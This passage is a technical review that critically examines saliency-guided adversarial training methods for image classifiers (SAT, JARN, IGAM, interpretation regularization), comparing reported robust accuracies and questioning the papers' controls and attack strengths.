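Their most useful baseline is a control without boxes. They train a model on images with uniform noise between −8/255 and 8/255, drawn separately for each value in the image. The table gives robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, in percent, under PGD-5 at the three budgets they tested.

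| Training method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (no perturbation) | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Uniform noise | 9.45 | 2.32 | 0.77 |
| SAT | 9.79 | 2.46 | 0.77 |
| PGD | 18.91 | 14.34 | 11.37 |
| PGD + noise | 19.57 | 15.49 | 11.66 |
| PGD-SAT | 20.56 | 16.38 | 12.91 |
| TRADES | 18.45 | 16.76 | 11.09 |
| TRADES + noise | 19.96 | 16.13 | 12.58 |
| TRADES-SAT | 20.04 | 16.45 | 12.96 |

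On Tiny ImageNet, random noise alone raises robust accuracy at 1/255 from the original model's 1.04% to 9.45%, and SAT with bounding boxes raises it to 9.79%. The boxes therefore add only 0.34 points at 1/255. They add 0.14 at 2/255 and nothing at 3/255, where both methods are close to the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 classes. According to the documentation in Olympus' *Tiny ImageNet*, the public test images have no labels, so the test presumably used the 10,000 validation images, in which case 0.34 points is 34 images. Mangla and colleagues averaged five training runs and observed "minimal variations", but they give no standard deviations.

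PGD training does far better than both. It beats SAT by 9 points at 1/255 and by nearly 11 at 3/255, where SAT has almost no robustness.

The same methods scored as follows on Flower-17:

| Training method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (no perturbation) | 63.20 | 48.01 | 34.20 |
| Uniform noise | 64.56 | 50.43 | 36.20 |
| SAT | 66.17 | 52.94 | 38.93 |
| PGD | 72.38 | 70.40 | 70.30 |
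| PGD + noise | 73.52 | 72.79 | 72.71 |
| PGD-SAT | 78.67 | 75.73 | 75.00 |
| TRADES | 74.56 | 73.89 | 73.67 |
| TRADES + noise | 76.47 | 74.26 | 74.00 |
| TRADES-SAT | 79.41 | 77.94 | 77.20 |

The annotations help more here, with SAT beating noise by 1.6 to 2.7 points and the gap growing with the budget. Masks may help because they follow an object's outline more closely than boxes do. Petals are also often brighter than the leaves around them, so darkening the flower and brightening the background may make the flower harder to recognise. Even so, SAT scores 38.9% at 3/255, well below the 70.3% from PGD training.

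The Flower-17 scores are also less precise than they look because the dataset is small. All six scores for PGD-SAT and TRADES-SAT match whole numbers of correct answers out of 136, a tenth of the 1,360 photographs. If the test set had 136 images, each image accounts for 0.74 percentage points, and SAT's lead over noise is two to four images.

Many of these images also have no hand-made mask, and Mangla and colleagues do not explain how they handled them. In *Delving into the whorl of flower segmentation*, Nilsback and Zisserman (2007) left out photographs with very small flowers, whole fields of flowers or no clear foreground, and dropped four classes altogether, including snowdrops and bluebells. That left 753 images from 13 classes with masks and 607 images without. Treating a missing mask as all background would brighten the entire photograph evenly, so mask-based training would give the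 four dropped classes a different perturbation from the rest. A network could learn to use that difference as a clue to the class, though it would be absent from the test images.

### Is the noise control strong enough?

SAT's small advantage over noise may not come from the annotations, because the methods also differ in two other ways, each of which could favour SAT.

One difference is that SAT uses stronger noise. Every component of a SAT perturbation has size 8/255, while the control draws each component uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255, for an average size of 4/255. In the early epochs, when the signs of SAT's perturbations are mostly random, SAT is in effect training on noise about twice as strong as the control's.

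Training time also differed, as Mangla and colleagues trained SAT for 200 epochs and the baselines for 100. A fair control would use random signs of full size for 200 epochs, which is SAT with $\alpha = 1$. The published results do not include this run for either dataset, so readers cannot separate the effect of the boxes from that of stronger noise and longer training.

The ablations, experiments that change one setting at a time, come closest to an answer. Mangla and colleagues ran them on CIFAR-100, which has no object annotations, so they used saliency maps from another model instead of drawn boxes. They first varied $\alpha$ and found that robust accuracy was higher when $\alpha^{10}$ was close to 1 than when it was close to 0.

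When $\alpha$ is near 0, there is no random phase, and each image gets the same perturbation on every pass. As they point out, this amounts to ordinary training on a shifted copy of the dataset, and there is no reason to expect it to make a model robust. With boxes, the model would just learn to classify photographs whose objects are slightly too dark.

They take the result at the other end as a sign that the saliency map is useful late in training. But raising $\alpha$ also adds noise. With the default $\alpha^{10} = 0.6$, about 10% of all components over the 200 epochs are random. With $\alpha^{10} = 0.9$ it would be about 41%, and at epoch 100 more than a third would still be random. If robustness improves as noise replaces the map, the noise may be causing most of the improvement. The decisive comparison is again with $\alpha = 1$, where a drop in accuracy would show that the map contributes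 something that noise of the same strength cannot.

They also varied the perturbation size $\epsilon_0$ and found that robust accuracy peaked in the middle of the range. They attribute this to SAT perturbations resembling real adversarial ones when both are small and diverging from them as $\epsilon_0$ grows. However, plain noise should also produce this peak, because very weak noise changes nothing and very strong noise makes the training images too different from the test images. The ablation is useful for choosing $\epsilon_0$ but provides little evidence about whether the direction of the perturbation is right.

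### Mixing the box pattern with PGD

Mangla and colleagues also combined SAT with real attacks. In PGD-SAT, the developer perturbs the input with either the SAT pattern or a PGD attack, chosen at random. TRADES-SAT does the same with the attack from TRADES. Their better results come from these mixtures.

On Tiny ImageNet, PGD-SAT beats PGD training by 1.5 to 2.0 points and PGD training with uniform noise by 0.9 to 1.3 points, so adding noise alone gives part of the gain. On Flower-17, PGD-SAT beats PGD training by 4.7 to 6.3 points and PGD training with noise by 2.3 to 5.2 points. In a test set of 136 images, the lead over PGD training with noise would be three to seven images.

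TRADES-SAT shows a similar pattern on Flower-17, but on Tiny ImageNet it beats TRADES with noise by less than 0.4 points at every budget. At 2/255, plain TRADES scores higher than both.

These gains are more consistent than those of SAT alone, and the annotations may be responsible for some of them. The low test budgets could also explain the gains. PGD training used a budget of 8/255, but the test stopped at 3/255. An attack of 1/255 changes an image so little that robust accuracy is close to clean accuracy, so it doesn't measure what a model gained by giving up clean accuracy to withstand 8/255. Replacing some of the PGD images with weaker SAT images makes training easier, which could raise clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 1/255 while lowering robust accuracy at 8/255. On Flower-17, PGD-SAT's lead over PGD training shrinks as the budget grows, from 6.3 to 5.3 to 4.7 points, but Tiny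 ImageNet shows no such trend. Results at 8/255 would settle the question, and so would clean accuracy, which the tables for these two datasets omit.

Uniform noise added to PGD training is also an imperfect control for this, because it perturbs the PGD images further, whereas PGD-SAT leaves some images without any attack. A better control would choose at random between a PGD attack and random signs of size 8/255.

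The comparison between PGD-SAT and the PGD baseline also doesn't hold the amount of training fixed. If PGD-SAT ran for 200 epochs and chose evenly between its two kinds of perturbation, it trained on about as many PGD-attacked images as the baseline did in 100 epochs, plus an equal number of SAT images. Longer training doesn't always help, though, since robust overfitting can set in. *Code for ECML-PKDD 2020 Paper*, which accompanies the study, has separate scripts for training with annotations alone, with PGD and with TRADES, so other researchers could run the missing comparisons.

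### A weak PGD baseline

A gain of one or two points over the PGD baseline on Tiny ImageNet means less because that baseline is very poor. It classifies only 18.9% of images correctly against five PGD steps with a budget of 1/255. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports 21.5% for a PGD-trained ResNet-18, a smaller network, against a much stronger attack of a hundred steps with a budget of 8/255. That model's clean accuracy was 46.3%.

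Several training choices could account for this. *Robust Alignment* used ten attack steps in training instead of five, a different optimiser with a carefully chosen schedule, and early stopping. Mangla and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and mention no early stopping. Their PGD model was far from what PGD training can achieve on this dataset, so a mixture that improves on it by 1.65 points might not improve on a well-trained PGD model.

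Training with a single gradient step is another missing baseline. SAT is meant to replace PGD with less computation, so it should be compared with other methods that do the same. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) compares single-step and PGD training on Tiny ImageNet. PGD training reached 21.7% accuracy under PGD-20 and 43.2% on clean images. FGSM-RS, which takes one step from a random starting point, reached 20.0% and 48.1% in under a third of the time.

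One gradient step therefore recovered most of the benefit of ten. SAT with boxes removes that step too, and it lost most of the benefit on the same dataset. A box cannot supply the gradient's sign at each pixel under the current weights. A saliency map from a trained network at least contains signs, but they come from a different model from the one being trained.

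## Do finer saliency maps from a teacher model work better?

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no boxes or masks, so Mangla and colleagues took the maps for SAT from a teacher, a network they had already trained on the same images. Unlike a box, a teacher's map can hold a different value for every pixel, positive or negative. Their results only partly support their conclusion that better maps produce more robust students. The choice of map makes a large difference, but neither a finer map nor a more robust teacher reliably produces a better student.

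### Four teachers and two kinds of map

The teachers were a ResNet-10 and a larger ResNet-34, each trained once normally and once with PGD. Each teacher produced one fixed saliency map per training image, for the correct class. The student was a ResNet-34, and its perturbations followed the usual SAT schedule, in which the map gradually replaces random signs.

Mangla and colleagues made coarse maps by turning heatmaps from Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, into bounding boxes. They made fine maps with guided backpropagation. Their derivation keeps only the sign of each value in a map, but their formula for the perturbation uses the map itself. If the experiments followed the formula, maps with larger values also produced stronger perturbations, which may explain some of the differences below.

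The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-5, in percent.

| Training method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (no perturbation) | 47.71 | 10.36 | 0.28 |
| Uniform noise | 61.23 | 22.85 | 2.56 |
| SAT, boxes, normal ResNet-10 | 59.61 | 22.12 | 1.77 |
| SAT, boxes, PGD-trained ResNet-10 | 57.34 | 19.94 | 1.91 |
| SAT, boxes, normal ResNet-34 | 56.75 | 20.62 | 1.74 |
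| SAT, boxes, PGD-trained ResNet-34 | 60.00 | 22.94 | 1.96 |
| SAT, fine maps, normal ResNet-10 | 10.87 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| SAT, fine maps, PGD-trained ResNet-10 | 63.33 | 26.79 | 3.69 |
| SAT, fine maps, normal ResNet-34 | 18.01 | 2.54 | 1.00 |
| SAT, fine maps, PGD-trained ResNet-34 | 62.67 | 23.76 | 1.28 |
| PGD | 77.89 | 73.10 | 61.18 |

The Grad-CAM++ boxes do no better than noise. All four versions score below noise at 1/255, and also on CIFAR-100, where they reach 31.0% to 33.0% against 33.2% for noise. Training the teacher with PGD lowers the score with the smaller teacher and raises it with the larger one.

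Fine saliency maps from PGD-trained teachers beat the noise control by 2.1 and 1.4 points at 1/255 on CIFAR-10, and by 1.1 and 1.6 points on CIFAR-100. These margins are small, and the control used weaker noise and half as many epochs. On CIFAR-10, PGD training beats the best SAT student by 15 points at 1/255 and by 57 points at 4/255.

Fine maps from normal teachers do serious harm. With the normal ResNet-10 as teacher, the student scores 10.87% at 1/255, which is 37 points below a network trained on unaltered images. The student probably did learn to classify images, because the corresponding student on CIFAR-100 still classified 56.6% of them correctly with random noise of up to 8/255. Mangla and colleagues don't explain the drop. The pattern in the map may reveal the label, since the teacher computes it for the correct class, and a student that relies on such a faint clue is easy to fool.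 However, Selvaraju and colleagues noted that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for different classes, which counts against this explanation.

### Which maps help?

Mangla and colleagues also tried other kinds of saliency map on CIFAR-100, with ResNet-10 teachers. Guided Grad-CAM++ multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM++ heatmap. The table again gives robust accuracy under PGD-5. For comparison, accuracy is 33.15% at 1/255 and 6.01% at 3/255 with noise, and 45.75% and 35.41% with PGD training.

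| Map | Normal teacher, 1/255 | PGD-trained teacher, 1/255 | Normal teacher, 3/255 | PGD-trained teacher, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 39.22 | 40.01 | 9.44 | 10.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 36.20 | 37.56 | 7.28 | 7.55 |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.53 | 34.29 | 3.50 | 6.84 |
| Guided Grad-CAM++ | 21.46 | 34.07 | 3.53 | 5.85 |
| Grad-CAM++ boxes | 31.98 | 32.88 | 5.48 | 6.31 |

SmoothGrad gives the best result for SAT with a single teacher. Even with a normally trained teacher, it beats noise by 6 points at 1/255 and beats guided backpropagation from a PGD-trained teacher by 5 points. Training the teacher with PGD adds only 0.8 points. On CIFAR-10, where Mangla and colleagues report no SmoothGrad results, the clearest gains came from teachers trained with PGD, but the CIFAR-100 results show that PGD training isn't always necessary.

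*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) offers a possible reason for the ranking. It tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same. Integrated gradients maps still looked similar, but the signs of their values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers became random.

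SAT depends on the signs in a saliency map. The two fine maps that failed the randomisation test are also the two that harm the student when the teacher is normal. The signs in SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps depend on what the teacher has learned. Grad-CAM passes the test, but turning its heatmap into a box discards everything except the location. This explanation fits the table, but it was made after the results were known and rests on five kinds of map. It also doesn't explain why guided backpropagation maps from normal and PGD-trained teachers lead to very different students. Those maps must differ in some way that the randomisation test doesn't capture.

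A finer or cleaner saliency map isn't necessarily a better one. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures much like guided backpropagation maps. Mangla and colleagues didn't report SAT results for plain gradient maps, which their derivation calls for. Those results would show whether SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the image helps or whether any real gradient would work as well.

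### Why would a PGD-trained teacher help?

Bhusal and colleagues point out that a model's training affects its saliency maps, and this applies to the teacher too. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason why adversarial training makes maps sparse. In a linear model, the sum of the absolute weights determines how far the best attack can lower the score. Adversarial training in effect penalises this sum, which tends to push small weights to zero. They proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit where the attack budget shrinks to zero while the number of images and neurons grows.

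A sparse map may highlight pixels that also matter for other robust networks, including the student. But if SAT keeps only the signs, it moves a pixel with a tiny score as far as one with a large score, which discards the sparsity. Using a PGD-trained teacher also requires the slow training that SAT was meant to avoid.

Later work from the same laboratory found that the choice of teacher matters for a different method, which trains the student to copy the teacher's gradients. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) reported 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 at 8/255 when the teacher was trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, and 46.6% when the teacher was trained with PGD on Tiny ImageNet and then normally on CIFAR-10.

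### Combining two teachers

Mangla and colleagues also trained students with two teachers, choosing at random between the teachers' guided backpropagation maps. Some teachers were sparse networks, which had 95% of their weights set to zero but were about as accurate as the full networks. The results are for CIFAR-10 under PGD-5.

| Teachers | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained ResNet-10 alone | 63.33 | 26.79 | 3.69 |
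| Sparse ResNet-34 alone | 60.18 | 23.56 | 2.76 |
| PGD-trained ResNet-10 and PGD-trained ResNet-34 | 63.20 | 24.20 | 1.71 |
| PGD-trained ResNet-10 and sparse ResNet-34 | 71.01 | 39.94 | 8.64 |
| Sparse ResNet-10 and PGD-trained ResNet-34 | 66.47 | 35.19 | 6.11 |
| Sparse ResNet-10 and sparse ResNet-34 | 60.07 | 29.11 | 4.55 |

The best pair of teachers reaches 71.01% at 1/255, almost 8 points above the better of the two teachers alone and 7 below PGD training. At 4/255, the pair is more than 50 points below PGD training. Combining two PGD-trained teachers works no better than using one. Mangla and colleagues suggest that maps from dissimilar teachers cover different kinds of adversarial perturbation.

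Using two teachers also keeps the training images varied. The randomness fades out with a single map, but with two, the perturbation keeps switching wherever the maps disagree. Dissimilar teachers therefore preserve more variation. A fair control would use one map and keep adding the same amount of random variation. *Code for ECML-PKDD 2020 Paper* includes a two-teacher training script that researchers could adapt for this comparison.

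Earlier evidence on variety is less encouraging. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) trained ImageNet classifiers partly on attacks computed against other, fixed networks. Adding a third fixed network to two others lowered the worst error under attacks transferred from unseen networks from 34.0% to only 33.4%. They concluded that the main benefit came from perturbations that the model being trained could not influence, and that variety added little. Unlike SAT, their method also attacks the current model in some batches.

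### Mixing teacher maps with PGD

Better maps do not seem to be responsible for the gains, because the harmful maps do not spoil PGD-SAT, the mixture of SAT and PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, PGD-SAT with guided backpropagation maps from the normal ResNet-10 scores 79.7% at 1/255 and 61.3% at 4/255, slightly above PGD training at both budgets. With maps from the PGD-trained ResNet-10, it scores 80.7% and 62.5%. Grad-CAM++ boxes from the PGD-trained ResNet-34 give 62.7% at 4/255, the highest of the six versions.

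The quality of the map thus makes little difference when training also uses PGD. Some of the gain probably comes from mixing weaker perturbations into PGD training, whatever their source. PGD training with uniform noise does better than PGD-SAT at a budget of 1/255, with 82.2%, but falls to 55.0% at 4/255, so PGD-SAT has an advantage over this control at larger budgets.

With TRADES, coarse boxes often work better than fine maps. TRADES-SAT with boxes from the PGD-trained ResNet-34 outperforms every version with fine maps at budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255 on CIFAR-10, and at all four budgets on CIFAR-100.

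### Stronger PGD attacks

PGD-5 is a short attack, so Mangla and colleagues repeated some of the CIFAR-100 tests with 20 and 40 steps and found similar improvements, but the comparison with noise is less clear. The SAT student in this table learned from guided backpropagation maps of the PGD-trained ResNet-10.

| Budget | Noise, PGD-5 | SAT, PGD-5 | Noise, PGD-20 | SAT, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
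| 1/255 | 33.15 | 34.29 | 36.39 | 34.79 |
| 2/255 | 13.50 | 14.73 | 12.22 | 13.94 |
| 3/255 | 6.01 | 6.84 | 5.25 | 5.28 |
| 4/255 | 3.22 | 4.22 | 2.29 | 2.38 |

Under PGD-20, noise scores 1.6 points higher than SAT at 1/255, SAT scores 1.7 points higher at 2/255, and the two are practically equal at the larger budgets. Both models' PGD-40 scores are within 0.2 points of their PGD-20 scores. There are no PGD-20 or PGD-40 tests for SmoothGrad maps or pairs of teachers, the two variants with the largest gains.

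The noise-trained model's score at 1/255 rises 3.2 points when the attack uses 20 steps instead of 5. More steps should make an attack at least as strong, so the two tests probably used different attack settings or different trained models. SAT's lead of 1.1 points under PGD-5 is smaller than this unexplained change.

In the main CIFAR-100 table, the PGD-5 row for PGD training with uniform noise has only three scores for four budgets, and the first is probably missing. If the first listed score, 42.67%, were for 1/255, it would be lower than the model's 50.76% at that budget under the stronger PGD-20, so the two figures couldn't describe the same model under comparable tests. The listed scores of 42.67, 36.10 and 30.64 more likely belong to 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255, where they closely match the PGD-20 scores of 41.61, 35.05 and 30.58. Under PGD-20, this control beats the best PGD-SAT model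 in the comparison by 2.7 points at 1/255 and trails it by 0.5 to 1.1 points at the other budgets.

### The attack built from saliency maps

SAT's most impressive scores come from the saliency attack of Mangla and colleagues. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

| Training method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (no perturbation) | 13.03 | 6.86 | 3.92 |
| Uniform noise | 19.63 | 10.48 | 6.10 |
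| PGD | 44.03 | 34.77 | 21.04 |
| SAT, fine maps, normal ResNet-10 | 51.78 | 49.02 | 42.75 |
| SAT, fine maps, PGD-trained ResNet-10 | 62.99 | 56.48 | 43.49 |
| SAT, boxes, PGD-trained ResNet-10 | 63.86 | 63.87 | 63.66 |

All three SAT students beat PGD training here, including the one that learned from harmful maps. Mangla and colleagues expected a large improvement because the attack is closely related to the training method.

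The last row shows that this attack is a weak test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking that a larger budget always makes an attack more successful, but quadrupling the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 barely changes the student's accuracy. Uniform noise of up to 16/255 lowers the student's accuracy to 54.8%, so the saliency attack is weaker than random noise against this model.

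A meaningful test needs an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one designed with knowledge of the finished defence. At a minimum, the attacker should use the student's own gradients. Training on perturbations from other models may offer little protection against such an attack. Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers that resisted attacks transferred from other networks but not multi-step attacks computed on the classifiers themselves. The box-trained SAT student has the same weakness. At 4/255, it classifies 63.9% of images correctly under the saliency attack but 4.0% under PGD-5.

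## Can a model become robust by learning to produce clear saliency maps?

Unlike SAT, several methods add a loss term that rewards the network for producing a particular kind of saliency map, and train mostly on non-adversarial images. These networks become more robust than ordinary ones. Much of the gain comes from smaller gradients, which a developer can get without saliency maps, but the direction of the gradient seems to matter too.

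### A loss on the gradient

Most of these methods minimise some version of

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x,\theta),y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(\nabla_x\Phi^{y}(x,\theta),\,m(x)\big).$$

The left term is the ordinary classification loss. In the right term, $m(x)$ is the target map for the image, $d$ measures how far the network's gradient is from that map, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some methods use the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the class score.

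One backward pass gives the input gradient. Reducing $d$ also requires calculating how that gradient would change if each weight changed, which is a second derivative. Software computes it by backpropagating again, through the calculation of the first gradient. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces this "double backpropagation" to 1992 and uses it to penalise large gradients.

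The second differentiation causes trouble for ReLU networks. Take a network with one pixel $a$, weights $v$ and $w$, and the score $w\,h(va)$, where $h$ is the activation function. The input gradient is $wv\,h'(va)$, and differentiating it with respect to $v$ gives

$$w\,h'(va) + wva\,h''(va).$$

For ReLU, $h''$ is zero everywhere except at the kink, so the second term disappears. Training can still rescale the slopes of active units, but without any information about which units a change in the weights would switch on or off. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested how much this matters in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* by penalising gradient size in two versions of a ResNet-50. With ReLU, clean accuracy fell sharply and robust accuracy barely rose. With a smooth activation function, the network was about as accurate and robust as one trained with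 PGD.

Developers can also avoid the second differentiation. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay, 2019) estimates the size of the gradient using finite differences, which measure how much the loss changes over a small step. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) adds two different random perturbations to an image and trains the student to match the difference between the teacher's outputs on the two copies. For small perturbations, this difference depends on the gradient, so matching it over many random pairs also matches the gradients.

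### Gradients that look like images

After the observation that robust networks have image-like gradients, Chan, Tay and colleagues (*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, 2019) trained a classifier to have such gradients. Their method, JARN, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. JARN adds a little uniform noise to a training image and computes the loss gradient. A small adaptor layer converts the gradient to the range of pixel values, and the discriminator estimates the probability that the result is a real training image. The classifier learns both to classify correctly and to fool the discriminator. Using JARN for only the last quarter of training worked about as well as using it throughout.

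Chan and colleagues proved that the discriminator loss reaches its minimum when every adapted gradient equals the image it was computed from, but they didn't prove that this is the only minimum. The discriminator receives one picture at a time, so a classifier would do equally well if its gradient for a cat looked like a photograph of a truck, as long as the gradients as a whole were distributed like the training images.

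These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent:

| Training method | Clean | PGD-5 | PGD-10 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform noise | 94.0 | 44.6 | 19.7 | 7.5 |
| Gradient-size penalty | 95.7 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| JARN | 93.9 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| JARN with one-step attacks | 84.8 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 46.7 |
| PGD training | 87.3 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 |

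JARN beats training with noise alone by only 5 to 8 points, so noise explains a large part of its robustness, at least against the weaker attacks. Noise may also help make the gradients clear. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found image-like gradients under randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

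JARN's accuracy is also still falling quickly at 20 steps, while the PGD-trained network's has nearly levelled off, so a longer attack would probably lower JARN's much further. On MNIST, JARN lost only 0.7 points to a 40-step attack with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is suspiciously little for a network trained without attacks. Chan and colleagues checked for gradient masking with attacks computed on other networks. These did less damage than direct attacks, which is evidence against masking but doesn't rule it out.

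JARN combined with one-step attacks looks much better than one-step training alone, which fell to 0.25% accuracy under PGD-5. But Sarkar and colleagues report only 0.26% for the combination under AutoAttack. Their table row lists the combination's clean accuracy with plain JARN's PGD scores, so it isn't clear which network they attacked.

The comparison with the gradient-size penalty is unconvincing too. Chan and colleagues conclude from it that image-like gradients make a network more robust than small ones do. But the penalised network had higher clean accuracy than the ordinary one, and every successful version of this penalty lowers accuracy, so the penalty was probably too weak to have much effect.

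### Copying a robust teacher's gradients

In *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (Chan, Tay and Ong, 2019), the target is the gradient of a robust teacher instead of an image. The method, input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM), starts with a PGD-trained teacher, often from a different dataset. The developer retrains only its last layer for the new task, then trains a student with

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{diff}}\,\|J_s - J_t\|_2^2.$$

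$J_s$ and $J_t$ are the student's and teacher's loss gradients for the same image. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ comes from a discriminator trained to distinguish the two gradients, and the last term is the squared distance between them. This distance is zero only if the gradients match in both size and direction, so if the teacher's gradients are small, the term pushes the student's to be small too.

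The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The two students of the Tiny ImageNet teacher differ only in how the developer enlarged the images to fit the teacher.

| Model | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student of MNIST teacher | 93.6 | 56.9 | 43.5 | not reported |
| Student of Tiny ImageNet teacher, interpolation | 88.7 | 47.6 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| Student of Tiny ImageNet teacher, learned enlargement | 93.2 | 44.5 | 32.4 | 18.7 |
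| PGD training | 87.3 | 47.3 | 45.9 | 45.3 |

With interpolation, the student is almost as robust as a PGD-trained model, even under a 100-step attack, and has slightly higher clean accuracy. It is also far more robust than its teacher, which scored 22.5% under PGD-100 after its last layer was retrained. This may be because the teacher's other layers stayed fixed, while the student could learn features suited to CIFAR-10.

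The MNIST result is stranger because the teacher had no robustness on this task to pass on. After retraining, the MNIST teacher classified only 33.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.12% under PGD-20, yet its student scored 43.5% under the same attack. The student's score had dropped 13 points between 10 and 20 steps. The score of the student with learned enlargement dropped by a similar amount, then lost another 14 points under a longer attack. Without a longer attack on the MNIST student, its score is weak evidence about whether robustness can pass between such different datasets.

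On CIFAR-100, with a teacher trained on CIFAR-10, most of the student's robustness came from the discriminator. Removing the discriminator lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 21.7% to 3.9%, while removing the squared distance lowered it to 16.0%. The student trained without a discriminator had a clean accuracy of 78.4%, almost the same as an ordinary network, which suggests that the squared distance alone hardly affected the student.

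### Separating direction from size

A network's gradient can be small, or point in a sensible direction, or both. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, gave each property its own term:

$$\mathcal{L} \;-\; \lambda_d\cos\big(\nabla_x\Phi^{y}(x),\,m(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda_m\,\|\nabla_x\Phi^{y}(x)\|_2.$$

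The cosine depends only on direction, and the last term only on size. They call the method Interpretation Regularization. The best targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained teacher, with all values within one standard deviation of the map's mean set to zero. They wanted to find out whether clear gradients cause robustness, so they included controls that the earlier studies lack. They did not propose the method as a practical defence, since it needs a robust teacher.

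One control randomly rearranged the pixels of every target map, which keeps its values but destroys the picture. Another used maps from an ordinary teacher. A third comparison was with *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018), which penalises the size of the gradients for all classes and uses no map. The table shows CIFAR-10 results under 40-step PGD for the group with the weaker of two robust teachers.

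| Training method | Clean | Euclidean budget 80/255 | Per-pixel budget 4/255 | Per-pixel budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00 | 11.84 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Size penalty, no map | 85.41 | 58.96 | 32.27 | 2.51 |
| Rearranged SmoothGrad map, robust teacher | 85.70 | 58.20 | 29.19 | 1.87 |
| Plain gradient map, ordinary teacher | 81.43 | 45.04 | 16.69 | 0.40 |
| SmoothGrad map, ordinary teacher | 84.39 | 53.84 | 28.00 | 1.84 |
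| Plain gradient map, robust teacher | 85.39 | 62.45 | 39.93 | 8.20 |
| SmoothGrad map, robust teacher | 85.69 | 63.71 | 46.64 | 14.25 |
| Adversarial training | 90.34 | 75.14 | 59.43 | 25.37 |

At 4/255, training with the rearranged maps gives about three fifths of the gain over ordinary training that the best maps give. This probably comes from the size term, since the rearranged maps are meaningless as pictures. At 8/255 they give only about an eighth of the gain, so the content of the map seems to matter more as the attack gets stronger.

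On MNIST, Noack and colleagues rearranged between 10% and 100% of the pixels. As the share rose, robust accuracy fell even though the gradients got smaller. If gradient size were all that mattered, smaller gradients should have made the network more robust. Penalizing gradient size without a map also produced smaller gradients and less robustness than the method with maps.

Comparing gradient sizes can mislead, because halving every class score halves the gradients but also halves the true class's lead, so the network is exactly as easy to attack. Noack and colleagues trained their networks to roughly the same clean validation loss, which makes large differences in the typical lead unlikely. A subtler problem is that they measured size as Euclidean length, whereas the sum of the absolute values matters under a per-pixel budget. The gradients $(3, -1)$ and $(3.16, 0)$ are equally long, but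 their sums are 4 and 3.16. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so two gradients of the same length can differ in this sum by a factor of up to 55.

A clear map with few large values could thus protect against per-pixel attacks simply because it is sparse. The results partly fit this explanation. SmoothGrad beats plain gradient maps by 6 to 7 points against per-pixel attacks but by only 1.3 points in the Euclidean test. Sparsity can't fully explain the results, though, because maps from the robust teacher also beat the size penalty under the Euclidean budget, by 3.5 to 4.8 points.

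The controls have two more limitations. Noack and colleagues tuned $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_m$ for plain gradient maps from the robust teacher and reused the values for every other map, which puts the rearranged maps and those from the ordinary teacher at a disadvantage. Also, a network can't learn to produce a randomly rearranged map, so the control with rearranged maps doesn't show what happens when a network learns a map unrelated to the object.

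### A curriculum of shrinking maps

Sarkar and colleagues extended IGAM into a method with two phases. The student never trains on attacked images, but its teacher has the same architecture and was trained on the same dataset with seven-step PGD. For the first 100 epochs, a discriminator term and a squared-distance term in the loss move the student's gradient for the true class towards the teacher's. The refinement phase keeps these terms and adds a similar pair that moves the student's loss gradient towards the teacher's saliency map, with all but the top 90% of pixels set to zero. The share of pixels kept drops by ten percentage points every 15 epochs, down to 50% for CIFAR-10.

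The idea is that an attacker should be able to change the decision only through the most important parts of the object. The attacker can still change every pixel, but changing those with a gradient near zero should have little effect.

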